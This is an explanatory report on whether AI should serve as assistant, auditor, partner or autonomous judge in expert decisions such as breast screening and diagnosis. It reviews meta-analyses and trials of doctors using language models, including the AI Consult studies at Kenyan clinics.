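# AI as assistant, auditor, partner or autonomous judge in high-stakes expert decisions

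## What roles can AI play in an expert decision?

Many important decisions are made by one trained person who examines the evidence in a case. A radiologist reads a scan, a judge sets bail, an underwriter approves a loan. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now produce a judgement from much the same evidence, and an institution that buys one has to decide whether to use it before, after or alongside the expert, or in the expert's place. Even when the software is identical, this choice changes which mistakes get through and who can stop them.

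In this report, an assistant gives advice or a draft to an expert, who then makes the decision. An auditor checks a decision the expert has already made and raises an alert when it disagrees. A partner judges the case independently, and a fixed rule combines its judgement with the human ones. An autonomous judge produces an output that takes effect without an expert reading the case. The roles differ in who judges first, who sees whose judgement, which cases an expert reads, and who has the final say over the outcome.

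### One scan, four roles

Take a woman who has a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast that doctors use to look for early tumours.

When AI acts as an assistant, it processes the image before the radiologist opens it and draws a box around any suspicious spot. The radiologist looks at both and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests, and is free to disregard the box.

When AI acts as an auditor, the radiologist reads the image without its help and records "normal". The software then compares its own result with the record. If the two match, nothing happens. If the software rated the image as suspicious, an alert reopens the case, and the radiologist decides whether to change the entry.

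AI can act as a partner only where a panel makes the decision. Many European breast screening programmes already have such a panel, because two radiologists read each mammogram independently and settle any disagreement in a consensus discussion. If AI replaces one of the two, its verdict can send a scan to consensus even when the remaining radiologist saw nothing wrong.

With an autonomous judge, the software rates the image as clear, a letter goes out, and no radiologist ever opens the file.

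| Role | Who judges first | Who sees whose judgement | Cases an expert reads | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | AI | Expert sees the AI's before deciding | All | Expert |
| Auditor | Expert | Expert sees the AI's afterwards, if they disagree | All | Expert |
| Partner | Both, separately | Neither, until both have judged | All | A fixed rule, such as consensus after a split |
| Autonomous judge | AI | No expert sees the AI's before it takes effect | None of those the AI settles | AI, unless someone contests the result |

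Real systems do not always fit in one row. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, distinguishes three ways of using AI in double reading. Software that acts as an independent second reader is a partner, and software whose marks both radiologists see as they read is an assistant. In the third, triage, the software sorts the scans, and its role depends on what happens to those it classes as normal.

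*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes a form of deferral, in which AI settles the cases it is sure of and passes the rest to an expert. The AI reads every mammogram first and gives it a score between 0 and 1. It classes scans below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as positive, and sends the rest to a radiologist. If this rule covers only one of two readings, another radiologist still looks at every scan, and the AI is a partner on the scans it settles. Without that second reading, the same rule and thresholds clear women whose scans no radiologist has looked at.

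It matters whether experts see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement, because people give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, gives machine-generated advice as an example of an anchor. A radiologist who has already seen the AI's box around a spot on a scan may still disagree with it, but can no longer offer an opinion formed without it.

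### Why "human in the loop" does not name a role

The phrase "human in the loop", which people often use to describe a safe arrangement, covers any arrangement in which a person must act before the AI's output takes effect. That person could be an expert who asks for advice and then decides, a panel member who votes alongside the software, or a clerk who signs a finished draft. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a "panoply of roles" that such a human might have to play.

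Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to define when a person is "in the loop" by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If no output can appear without the person, they are in the loop, and work like a gate. If the output appears anyway and the person can only stop or change it, they are "on the loop", and work like a switch. The test is clear, but it counts a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", so even someone who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking is in the loop. Baum and Laux accept this awkward consequence.

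Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, look instead at how far the human's input can change the result. Their example is route-planning software. A driver who can only accept or reject a single route is doing what they call trivial monitoring. A driver who chooses among several routes performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the software asks when the driver is travelling and what they need to bring, and may suggest the train. A clerk who can only accept or reject a finished draft would count as a trivial monitor, which Chiodo and colleagues equate with being on the loop, whereas Baum and Laux would put the same clerk in the loop.

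The four questions describe the clerk's case more usefully. The AI judges first, and the clerk sees its judgement and formally has the final say, so the AI nominally counts as an assistant. If no expert reads the cases, it is an autonomous judge whose decisions the clerk signs.

### Misses and false alarms

Any person or system answering a yes-or-no question can make two kinds of error. A miss is a real case that goes unflagged, and a false alarm is a flagged case that isn't real. Suppose 1,000 women have mammograms and 10 of them have breast cancer. A radiologist calls back 48 women, including 8 of the 10 with cancer and 40 of the 990 without. That makes 2 misses and 40 false alarms.

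Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a judge catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the judge correctly clears, here 950 out of 990, or about 96%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the condition is rare. The radiologist was right about 958 of 1,000 women, or 95.8%. A program that cleared everyone would be right about 990, or 99%, but would find no cancers.

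Most AI systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the system raises a flag. In the example, lowering that threshold might catch a ninth cancer but increase false alarms from 40 to 99. Sensitivity would rise to 90% and specificity would fall to 90%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which accuracy figures don't measure.

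Human experts can have surprisingly high error rates. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark. First readings by a radiologist had a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 97.8%, while double reading with arbitration had a sensitivity of 73.9% and a specificity of 97.9%. The reference standard included 24 months of follow-up, so some of the cancers counted as missed may have been too small to see at the time of the scan. Still, the two sensitivities differ by ten percentage points, so a claim that AI "matches the experts" means little unless it specifies whether the AI matched a single reader or double reading.

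### Levels of automation

Engineers divided work between people and machines long before hospitals had AI. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and set out a ten-level scale of automation, ranging from a human doing everything to the computer deciding and acting by itself.

A single scale gives one number to a system that may automate some parts of a job and leave others alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the mammogram case, a machine might find every suspicious spot (analysis, highly automated) while a radiologist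 decides on the recall (decision, manual) and a computer sends the letter (action, fully automatic). They proposed choosing the levels mainly by their effect on human performance, since automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and secondarily by reliability and the consequences of errors.

Neighbouring levels can differ more than they appear to. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux point out that this is a difference in kind, because if the human is asleep, nothing happens at level 5, but the machine proceeds at level 6.

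Several scales of this sort now exist. Carmakers and regulators use the SAE J3016 levels of driving automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank, borrows a five-level scale for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. That scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In workplace research, *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews to distinguish assistants, arbiters and managers.

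Ranking by autonomy, though, doesn't distinguish all the roles AI can play in an expert decision. An assistant and an auditor would rank the same because both leave the expert with the same authority, but an assistant gives its output before the expert has formed a view and an auditor gives it afterwards. It is also unclear where a partner would rank.

Official labels don't always match the roles in this report. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes US doctors use for billing, sorts medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous services in *CPT Appendix S*, which dates from 2021 and which a panel revised in May 2026. An older version, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, divides "autonomous" into three levels. At Level I the software reaches a conclusion but a physician or other qualified professional must act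 to implement it, so by the definitions above it is an assistant. At Level II the software initiates the diagnosis or treatment options, with an alert and a chance to override. Only Level III software is an autonomous judge in the full sense, because it starts managing the patient unless a professional takes the initiative to contest it.

### Changing only the role

A sentence in the prompt is enough to assign a role to a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) screened 263 papers on LLMs in decision-making, kept the 113 that had a human in the loop, and extracted 17 recurring role patterns. Most are varieties of assistant. One explains another model's prediction, one argues for the next-best option, and one, the "implicit reasoner", helps a person think but is instructed not to give the answer. The "judge" pattern,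 in which an LLM grades existing output, is close to an auditor. A "second opinion" is a partner if the model works without seeing the first opinion, and nearer an auditor if it sees it. The autonomous judge hardly appears because the review excluded systems designed to bypass people.

They then tested whether the role alone changes the answers. The material was 100 written radiology reports on patients at Stanford with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Half had one. Chappidi and colleagues had first removed every report containing "embol", to leave the less obvious cases. They gave all 100 to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, under seven prompts that differed only in the role and the information that came with it. Converted into errors, the results look like this:

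| Role in the prompt | Misses (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | 6 | 1 |
| Prediction with an explanation | 7 | 0 |
| "You are a doctor" | 6 | 0 |
| Second opinion, doctor said positive | 5 | 1 |
| Second opinion, doctor said negative | 10 | 0 |
| Judge of an AI model's "positive" | 3 | 2 |
| Judge of an AI model's "negative" | 6 | 7 |

Telling the model what a doctor had concluded affected its answers more than telling it that it was a doctor, which made almost no difference. When the fictional doctor's verdict changed from positive to negative, the model's answer changed the same way for six reports, and five of those six patients had a clot. The difference between the two second-opinion prompts is small (p = 0.03, in a set of 21 pairwise comparisons), so it is weak evidence on its own. The variation across all seven prompts is much harder to attribute to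 chance (p < 0.0001).

The results differed most between the two prompts that supplied a negative verdict. The model flagged 40 reports when the verdict came from a doctor. It flagged 51 when the verdict came from an AI model and the task was to rate it as accurate or inaccurate, catching four more clots but raising seven more false alarms. Chappidi and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the first opinion. They may be right, but the question changed too, so this design cannot separate the two effects.

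No clinician took part, each role had only one wording, and half the sample was positive, compared with about 5% of the pool it came from. The error counts therefore don't predict how many errors a hospital would see, and a newer model might react differently to the same prompts. The comparison does isolate the effect of the prompt fairly well, because the reports and the model stayed the same throughout.

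Chappidi and colleagues also asked the model to explain verdicts it had not reached itself. For one report, they asked it to explain a positive result and, separately, a negative one. Both times it cited the same small filling defect, a gap in the contrast dye inside an artery, calling it "indicative of a pulmonary embolism" in one answer and saying it "may not meet the threshold" for a diagnosis in the other. A radiologist who saw only one of these explanations could not have known that the model could also explain the opposite result.

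## Does AI advice improve an expert's decision?

Most research on people working with AI concerns the assistant role. AI advice can make an expert's decision worse, because the expert has to recognise bad advice before ignoring it, usually without knowing the right answer, and people often fail at that.

### Following and rejecting advice

A doctor compares the AI's diagnosis, score or mark on an image with their own reading of the case, and a judge might compare a defendant's risk score with their own impression. If the two agree, the expert normally goes ahead, even when both are wrong. If they differ, the expert must decide whether to follow the advice. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

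Suppose a doctor and an AI system separately diagnose the same 100 patients. The doctor gets 70 right and the AI gets 80, but they don't always fail on the same patients:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 20 | 10 |

Now the doctor sees the AI's answers and may change their own. Advice can change the doctor's score only in the 30 cases where one of them is right and the other wrong. A doctor who never follows it still scores 70, and one who always follows it scores 80. A doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad, and follows it half the time, gains 10 of the 20 cases that only the AI had right and loses 5 of the 10 that only the doctor had right. The resulting score of 75 is better than the doctor's alone but worse than the AI's.

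To beat the AI's score of 80, the doctor has to be right more often than wrong when rejecting its advice. If they accept the good advice in 16 cases out of 20 and reject the bad advice in 7 out of 10, they score 83. This is called synergy, meaning that a human and AI together do better than either does alone. Beating the doctor's own score of 70 is much easier, because the doctor only has to gain more from good advice than they lose from bad advice.

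Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received, can make it harder for experts to compare AI advice with their own judgment. A doctor who sees the AI's answer before thinking about the case may over-rely on it, building their own view around it and never noticing a reason to disagree. Under-reliance can occur when a doctor has already settled on a diagnosis and defends it against a better suggestion.

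### Better than the human, or better than both?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They come from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 screened, that reported how people did alone, how AI did alone and how the two did together. The paper expresses its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

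| Human and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where the human was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
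| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI advice usually improved people's work, but on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone. Advice worked less well in decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options and which include most high-stakes expert judgements, than in creation tasks such as writing or making images.

For an institution choosing a role for AI, the most important factor is whether people or the AI perform better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was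 better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better than the AI also know better when to trust it. This fits the figures but remains a hypothesis, since few of the experiments measured that judgment directly. As AI systems overtake experts in more tasks, more decisions fall into the group where giving a human the final say lowered performance.

Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's answer and stating its confidence, made no significant difference across the experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results apply mainly to AI as an assistant and provide little evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and to AI in advance. Those showed a small gain (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

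Almost all the variation between results (97.7%) reflects real differences between experiments, whose participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers paid by the task. A hospital therefore can't tell from the average how AI advice would affect its own experts' decisions.

### Did the experiments let people learn?

The expert in the worked example needs to know when the AI tends to fail, and experience could teach them that. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the experiments gave people almost no experience. They coded the same 74 studies for opportunities to learn. Typically, people did one session of about 30 cases without practice, and only 10 of the 74 studies included any feedback afterwards on which answers had been right.

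Synergy was slightly positive when people got feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly negative when they didn't (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a gap between them is weak. The gap was larger when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 (credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was +0.30, but this figure draws on only 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help people who can check over time whether the AI deserves trust, and otherwise may just make the AI more convincing.

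They acknowledge that the evidence is weak. None of the studies deliberately gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Their objection still weakens any claim that people cannot use AI well, because a single session of 30 cases without feedback is a poor test of that.

It is less clear that learning would make AI work well as an assistant in a hospital. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn badly when feedback is late or noisy, and feedback in much expert work is like that. A radiologist who dismisses the AI's mark on a mammogram may find out a year later that there was a tumour, or may never find out. Learning that the AI is usually better is also different from learning in which cases it is worse. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to side with a better-performing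 AI when they had informative signals. That brings the pair's performance closer to the AI's, but to exceed it the person must recognise the cases where the AI is worse.

### Doctors with a language model

Many of the participants in those experiments were not real experts, but since 2023 researchers have run a series of trials in which doctors get advice from a large language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. Blinded graders marked the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of 2 points had a confidence interval from −4 to 8, which rules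 out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

This result became famous and has many proposed explanations. The doctors may have written poor prompts, anchored on their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial did not test any of these explanations. The result also comes from a 2023 chatbot used by doctors who often had little practice with one.

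Later trials found more benefit for doctors who used AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gave 92 physicians five written cases and asked what they would do next for the patient, a question that often has no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) than those without it. They also took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that compares the two trials. But *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

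Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better-designed assistant would help doctors more. They reused the cases and marking scheme from Goh's diagnostic trial but replaced the plain chatbot with a version of GPT-4 given detailed instructions to analyse the case, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each suggestion. Some of the seventy physicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The others answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's view and could revise their answers.

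Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, against 75% with ordinary sources. The AI alone averaged 87%. Everett and colleagues credit the design for the difference from the earlier trial, because doctors without AI scored almost the same in both trials, as did GPT-4 alone. Experience with AI may also explain it, since about a third of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

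The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's opinion, so their rise to 82% includes any gain from simply looking at the case again. The comparison with AI alone uses only 30 of the AI's answers, too few to show that assisted doctors performed as well as the AI.

The AI's advice raised the lowest scores more than the highest. On the parts of the test about the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's second opinion, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12. These doctors gained far more from good advice than they lost to bad advice.

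### Does it matter who goes first?

Overall, doctors in Everett's trial who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3 points apart from those who formed their own opinion first, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10. On final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). This runs against the common advice to let the expert think first, though the AI was usually right in these test cases, so anchoring on its opinion would have done little harm.

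Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI worked first, and 48% of the time when it had already seen the doctor's answers, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. GPT-4o behaved similarly when Chappidi and colleagues told it what a fictional doctor had concluded. An AI influenced by the doctor's answer is a poor check on it, so a simple precaution is to have the software record its own answer before anyone shows it the doctor's.

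*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared the orders on 82 difficult endocrinology cases (hormone disorders, many of them very rare). PULSE, the system tested, combines a language model with searches of the medical literature. On its own, it listed the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 23% for residents, 35% for junior specialists and 66% for one senior specialist.

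In a study by Huang and colleagues, five junior specialists made their own diagnoses and then reviewed the AI's (serial collaboration). They corrected 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes, and their final diagnoses were right in 48% to 56% of cases. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the AI's output from the start (concurrent collaboration) and were right in 45% to 62% of cases.

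The serial group, who saw the AI's advice late, followed it more closely than the concurrent group, who had it from the beginning. A simple theory of anchoring predicts the opposite. Correlations between each doctor's final diagnoses and the AI's ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 in the serial group and from 0.29 to 0.75 in the concurrent group. Huang and colleagues think late advice pulls people towards it, while advice that is there from the beginning becomes one more source of ideas. That may be right, but there were only eleven doctors, and different doctors worked in each way. The best doctor in the concurrent group beat the AI's own score by four cases out of 82, which nobody in the serial group managed, but a margin that small could easily be luck.

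The order of advice, then, does affect how doctors use it, but nobody has shown that either order reliably gives better decisions.

### Good advice left unused

In several of these trials, ignoring the AI harmed doctors' decisions more than trusting it too much. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) built a test from electronic consultations, in which a general doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They reworked the Stanford cases so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists rated whether each of thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a particular medical test, would help or harm the patient.

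In the randomised part of the study, 101 experienced generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They did two with conventional resources, two with a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with anything they liked, including commercial medical AI. In this crossover design, each doctor served as their own comparison. Plans scored higher for including appropriate actions and leaving out inappropriate ones, and errors that could cause serious harm counted for more.

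Access to AI produced a modest but statistically significant improvement in doctors' plans, though assisted doctors still scored below the leading AI models working alone. Some doctors with access never used it. Those who wrote to the assistant sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans.

Wu and colleagues then calculated how doctors' plans would have scored if they had added every recommendation the assistant made. The combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it, so the doctors were contributing something that the AI had missed. This is a more hopeful sign of synergy than the diagnostic trials offer, perhaps because a plan can include good ideas from both the doctor and the AI. In diagnosis, the doctor has to choose between rival answers, since a patient can have only one correct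 main diagnosis.

However, the combined score was calculated, and no doctor produced such a plan. The marking also favoured thorough plans, because it accounted for harm to the patient but not cost, and the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. A busy doctor who writes a short note would lose marks for things they would have done anyway.

*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap between software and assisted doctors. The system, also called RareLens, combines the answers of several language models to help with rare diseases, from suspecting one at a first visit to predicting how the patient will fare. Chen and colleagues tested it on the past records of 1,287 patients, 371 of whom had a rare disease, and compared it with 23 physicians from ten hospitals. A case counted as a success only if every step was right. RareLens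 alone succeeded in 21.3% of the rare cases, physicians using it in 10.0%, and unaided physicians in 0.8%.

Much of the gap arose at the first step. RareLens flagged 78% of the patients with a rare disease, while assisted physicians flagged 57% and unaided ones 37%. Assisted physicians therefore cleared at least 80 of these patients whom the software had correctly flagged. The opposite error, abandoning a correct answer after seeing the software's, was much less common. When physicians reviewed the software's screening results, they corrected 49.8% of their own mistakes and abandoned only 7.3% of their correct answers.

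Chen and colleagues had the physicians commit to an assessment before seeing the software's. They suggest that anchoring on that assessment, and a general reluctance to take advice from algorithms, may have held the doctors back, but they measured neither. The gap looks larger in this test than it might elsewhere, because the test used rare diseases, which doctors seldom see, and required four consecutive correct steps, which compounds small differences at each one. The team that built RareLens also ran the comparison. Even so, an institution planning to use it as an assistant would want to know why half the software's successes disappeared once a doctor made the decisions.

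### When the advice is wrong

Doctors are sometimes right to distrust AI advice, and one trial tested the effect of deliberately bad advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial, for which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university recruited 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came without AI advice, some with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and some with predictions from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction.

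Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that ordinary AI advice with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while biased advice lowered it by 11.3. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time, a co-senior author told CLP Magazine. Explanations did not protect them from the biased model, which fits the poor record of explanations in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

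The harm from bad advice was thus about two and a half times the benefit from good advice. On these figures, advice would do more harm than good overall if a hospital's model was biased for more than about 28% of its patients. This is rough arithmetic from one set of written cases, but it shows why average accuracy is not enough to judge a model. A model could be excellent for most patients and still consistently mislead doctors about the same kind of patient.

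The clinicians in Jabbour's study seem to have trusted AI advice too much and the physicians in the RareLens study too little, but both groups had difficulty telling good advice from bad. Getting doctors to trust AI more would have helped the RareLens physicians but led Jabbour's clinicians to make worse decisions.

### Trials with real patients

All the medical results so far come from written cases. Many began as real patients' records, but someone had already questioned and examined the patient and chosen what to write down, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. The sessions were also too short to show whether doctors lose skill after years of relying on AI. In the meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain, and called for trials in ordinary clinical work.

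Breast screening has had such trials, but the main trial of advice from language models is in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The patients saw clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to an electronic record system with an AI assistant and 51 to the same system without it. The assistant read what the officer typed, suggested diagnoses and treatments, and showed a green, yellow or red alert. Officers could ignore its advice.

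Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the plausible range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

A panel of clinicians who did not know which officers had used AI also reviewed 2,000 of the consultations. With AI, the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The panel worked from the written records, so some of the improvement may be better note-taking. Even if care did improve, it is not surprising that patients' outcomes barely changed. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, as one of the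 researchers, Alastair Denniston, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

The Kenyan trial also shows how clinicians respond to warnings about real patients. The panel examined 1,000 consultations in which the assistant had raised a red alert. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their choice clinically justified in only 284. Since so little of the advice was bad, over-reliance can explain only a small part of the other 716. In most of those cases, the officer must have followed sound advice partly or not at all.

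Clinicians also don't always use an assistant that is available. Officers at the same clinics used an earlier version in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations in 2024, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. By the end of the three months, use had reached about 80% of consultations at clinics such as Kangemi but was still around 40% at others.

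## What does AI add when it checks a decision already made?

When AI acts as an auditor, experts form their own view first, and the software alerts them only when its answer differs from theirs. The expert, or sometimes a third person, then looks at the case again. How many mistakes this catches depends on the software, how often the expert errs to begin with, and whether anyone acts on the alerts.

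### The yield of a check

The number of errors an auditor corrects is a product of three quantities:

errors corrected = errors made × share the AI detects × share of correct alerts accepted

The doctor in the earlier example got 30 of 100 diagnoses wrong, and the AI system had the right answer for 20 of those 30. If the doctor accepts 16 of the 20 correct alerts, the yield is 16 corrected errors (30 × 2/3 × 4/5). Even excellent software corrects almost no errors if the expert rarely makes them or dismisses every alert.

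The AI also raised false alerts in 10 of the cases that the doctor got right. Those alerts take time to review, and if they lead the doctor to change 3 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, the net gain falls to 13.

When errors are rare, most alerts are false. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 mammograms and clears 952 women, 2 of whom have cancer. If the software flags one of those 2 and 5% of the 950 healthy women, the radiologist gets about 49 alerts, 48 of them false. At two minutes each, checking them takes more than an hour and a half and finds at most one cancer. A hospital might accept that extra work to find a cancer, but few institutions would accept it to catch a trivial slip.

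### Before the decision takes effect, or afterwards

A check can prevent harm only if it comes in time. Penda Health, the social enterprise that runs the clinics in the Kenyan trial, learned this while building AI Consult, the tool tested there. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first ran the check when a clinician sent the patient on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Penda moved the check to the moment the clinician finishes typing in a field such as diagnosis or medications. Some clinicians were still writing their notes after patients had gone to collect their drugs, so Penda had to coach them to type during the visit.

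A later check can't help the patient, but it interrupts nobody and can measure how often errors happen in a sample of cases or in all of them. For clinicians without access to AI Consult, Penda ran the software in a "shadow mode" that logged alerts without displaying them. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the finished records. Ratings by GPT-4.1 and a physician of how well a clinician had taken the patient's history fell within one point of each other on a five-point scale 87% of the time, compared with 78% for two physicians. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinics could use such grades for routine quality review, provided physicians validate them on a subset of cases.

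An institution can also check for only one kind of error. In German breast screening, for example, the "safety net" alert checks only scans that a radiologist has cleared. Such a check at best halves the problem of false alerts, because it still covers nearly everyone when most people are healthy. The alert can only lead a radiologist to reverse a clearance, so it reduces misses but adds a false alarm each time the radiologist accepts a false alert.

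### Do people act on the alerts?

AI Consult uses GPT-4o and a traffic-light display. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up alert before continuing, but can still keep the original decision. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that "on any other day" she would have sent home an infant with a whooshing heart sound. She credits the tool for her decision to refer him, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

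Korom and colleagues studied almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated the records of 5,666 visits. After a one-month settling-in period, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%). That amounts to avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

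These reductions imply that the reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Either care at these clinics has serious problems or the reviewers set a high bar, and probably both. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

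The change over time shows how much the last factor in the formula matters. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At the start it was 35% to 40% for clinicians who saw the alerts and about the same for those who didn't, so the alerts were changing little. Treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, a difference that chance could explain. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a colleague at each clinic to coach others, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers on unresolved alerts. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Because Penda improved the software and coached its users at about the same time, the study can't show how much each contributed.

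In the later trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which added no incentives or enforcement, officers often followed valid alerts only partly or not at all. The acceptance share in the formula was between a fifth and three quarters, depending on how much partial compliance counts.

Neither study showed that patients recovered better. In the earlier one, 3.8% of patients with AI Consult and 4.3% without it said at a follow-up call that they weren't feeling better. The difference was not significant, and only about four in ten patients answered the call. OpenAI paid for that study and helped analyse it, but had no part in designing or analysing the later trial.

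The effect on visit length is also unsettled. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. At that rate, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, although they also avoided other kinds of errors in that time. In the later trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

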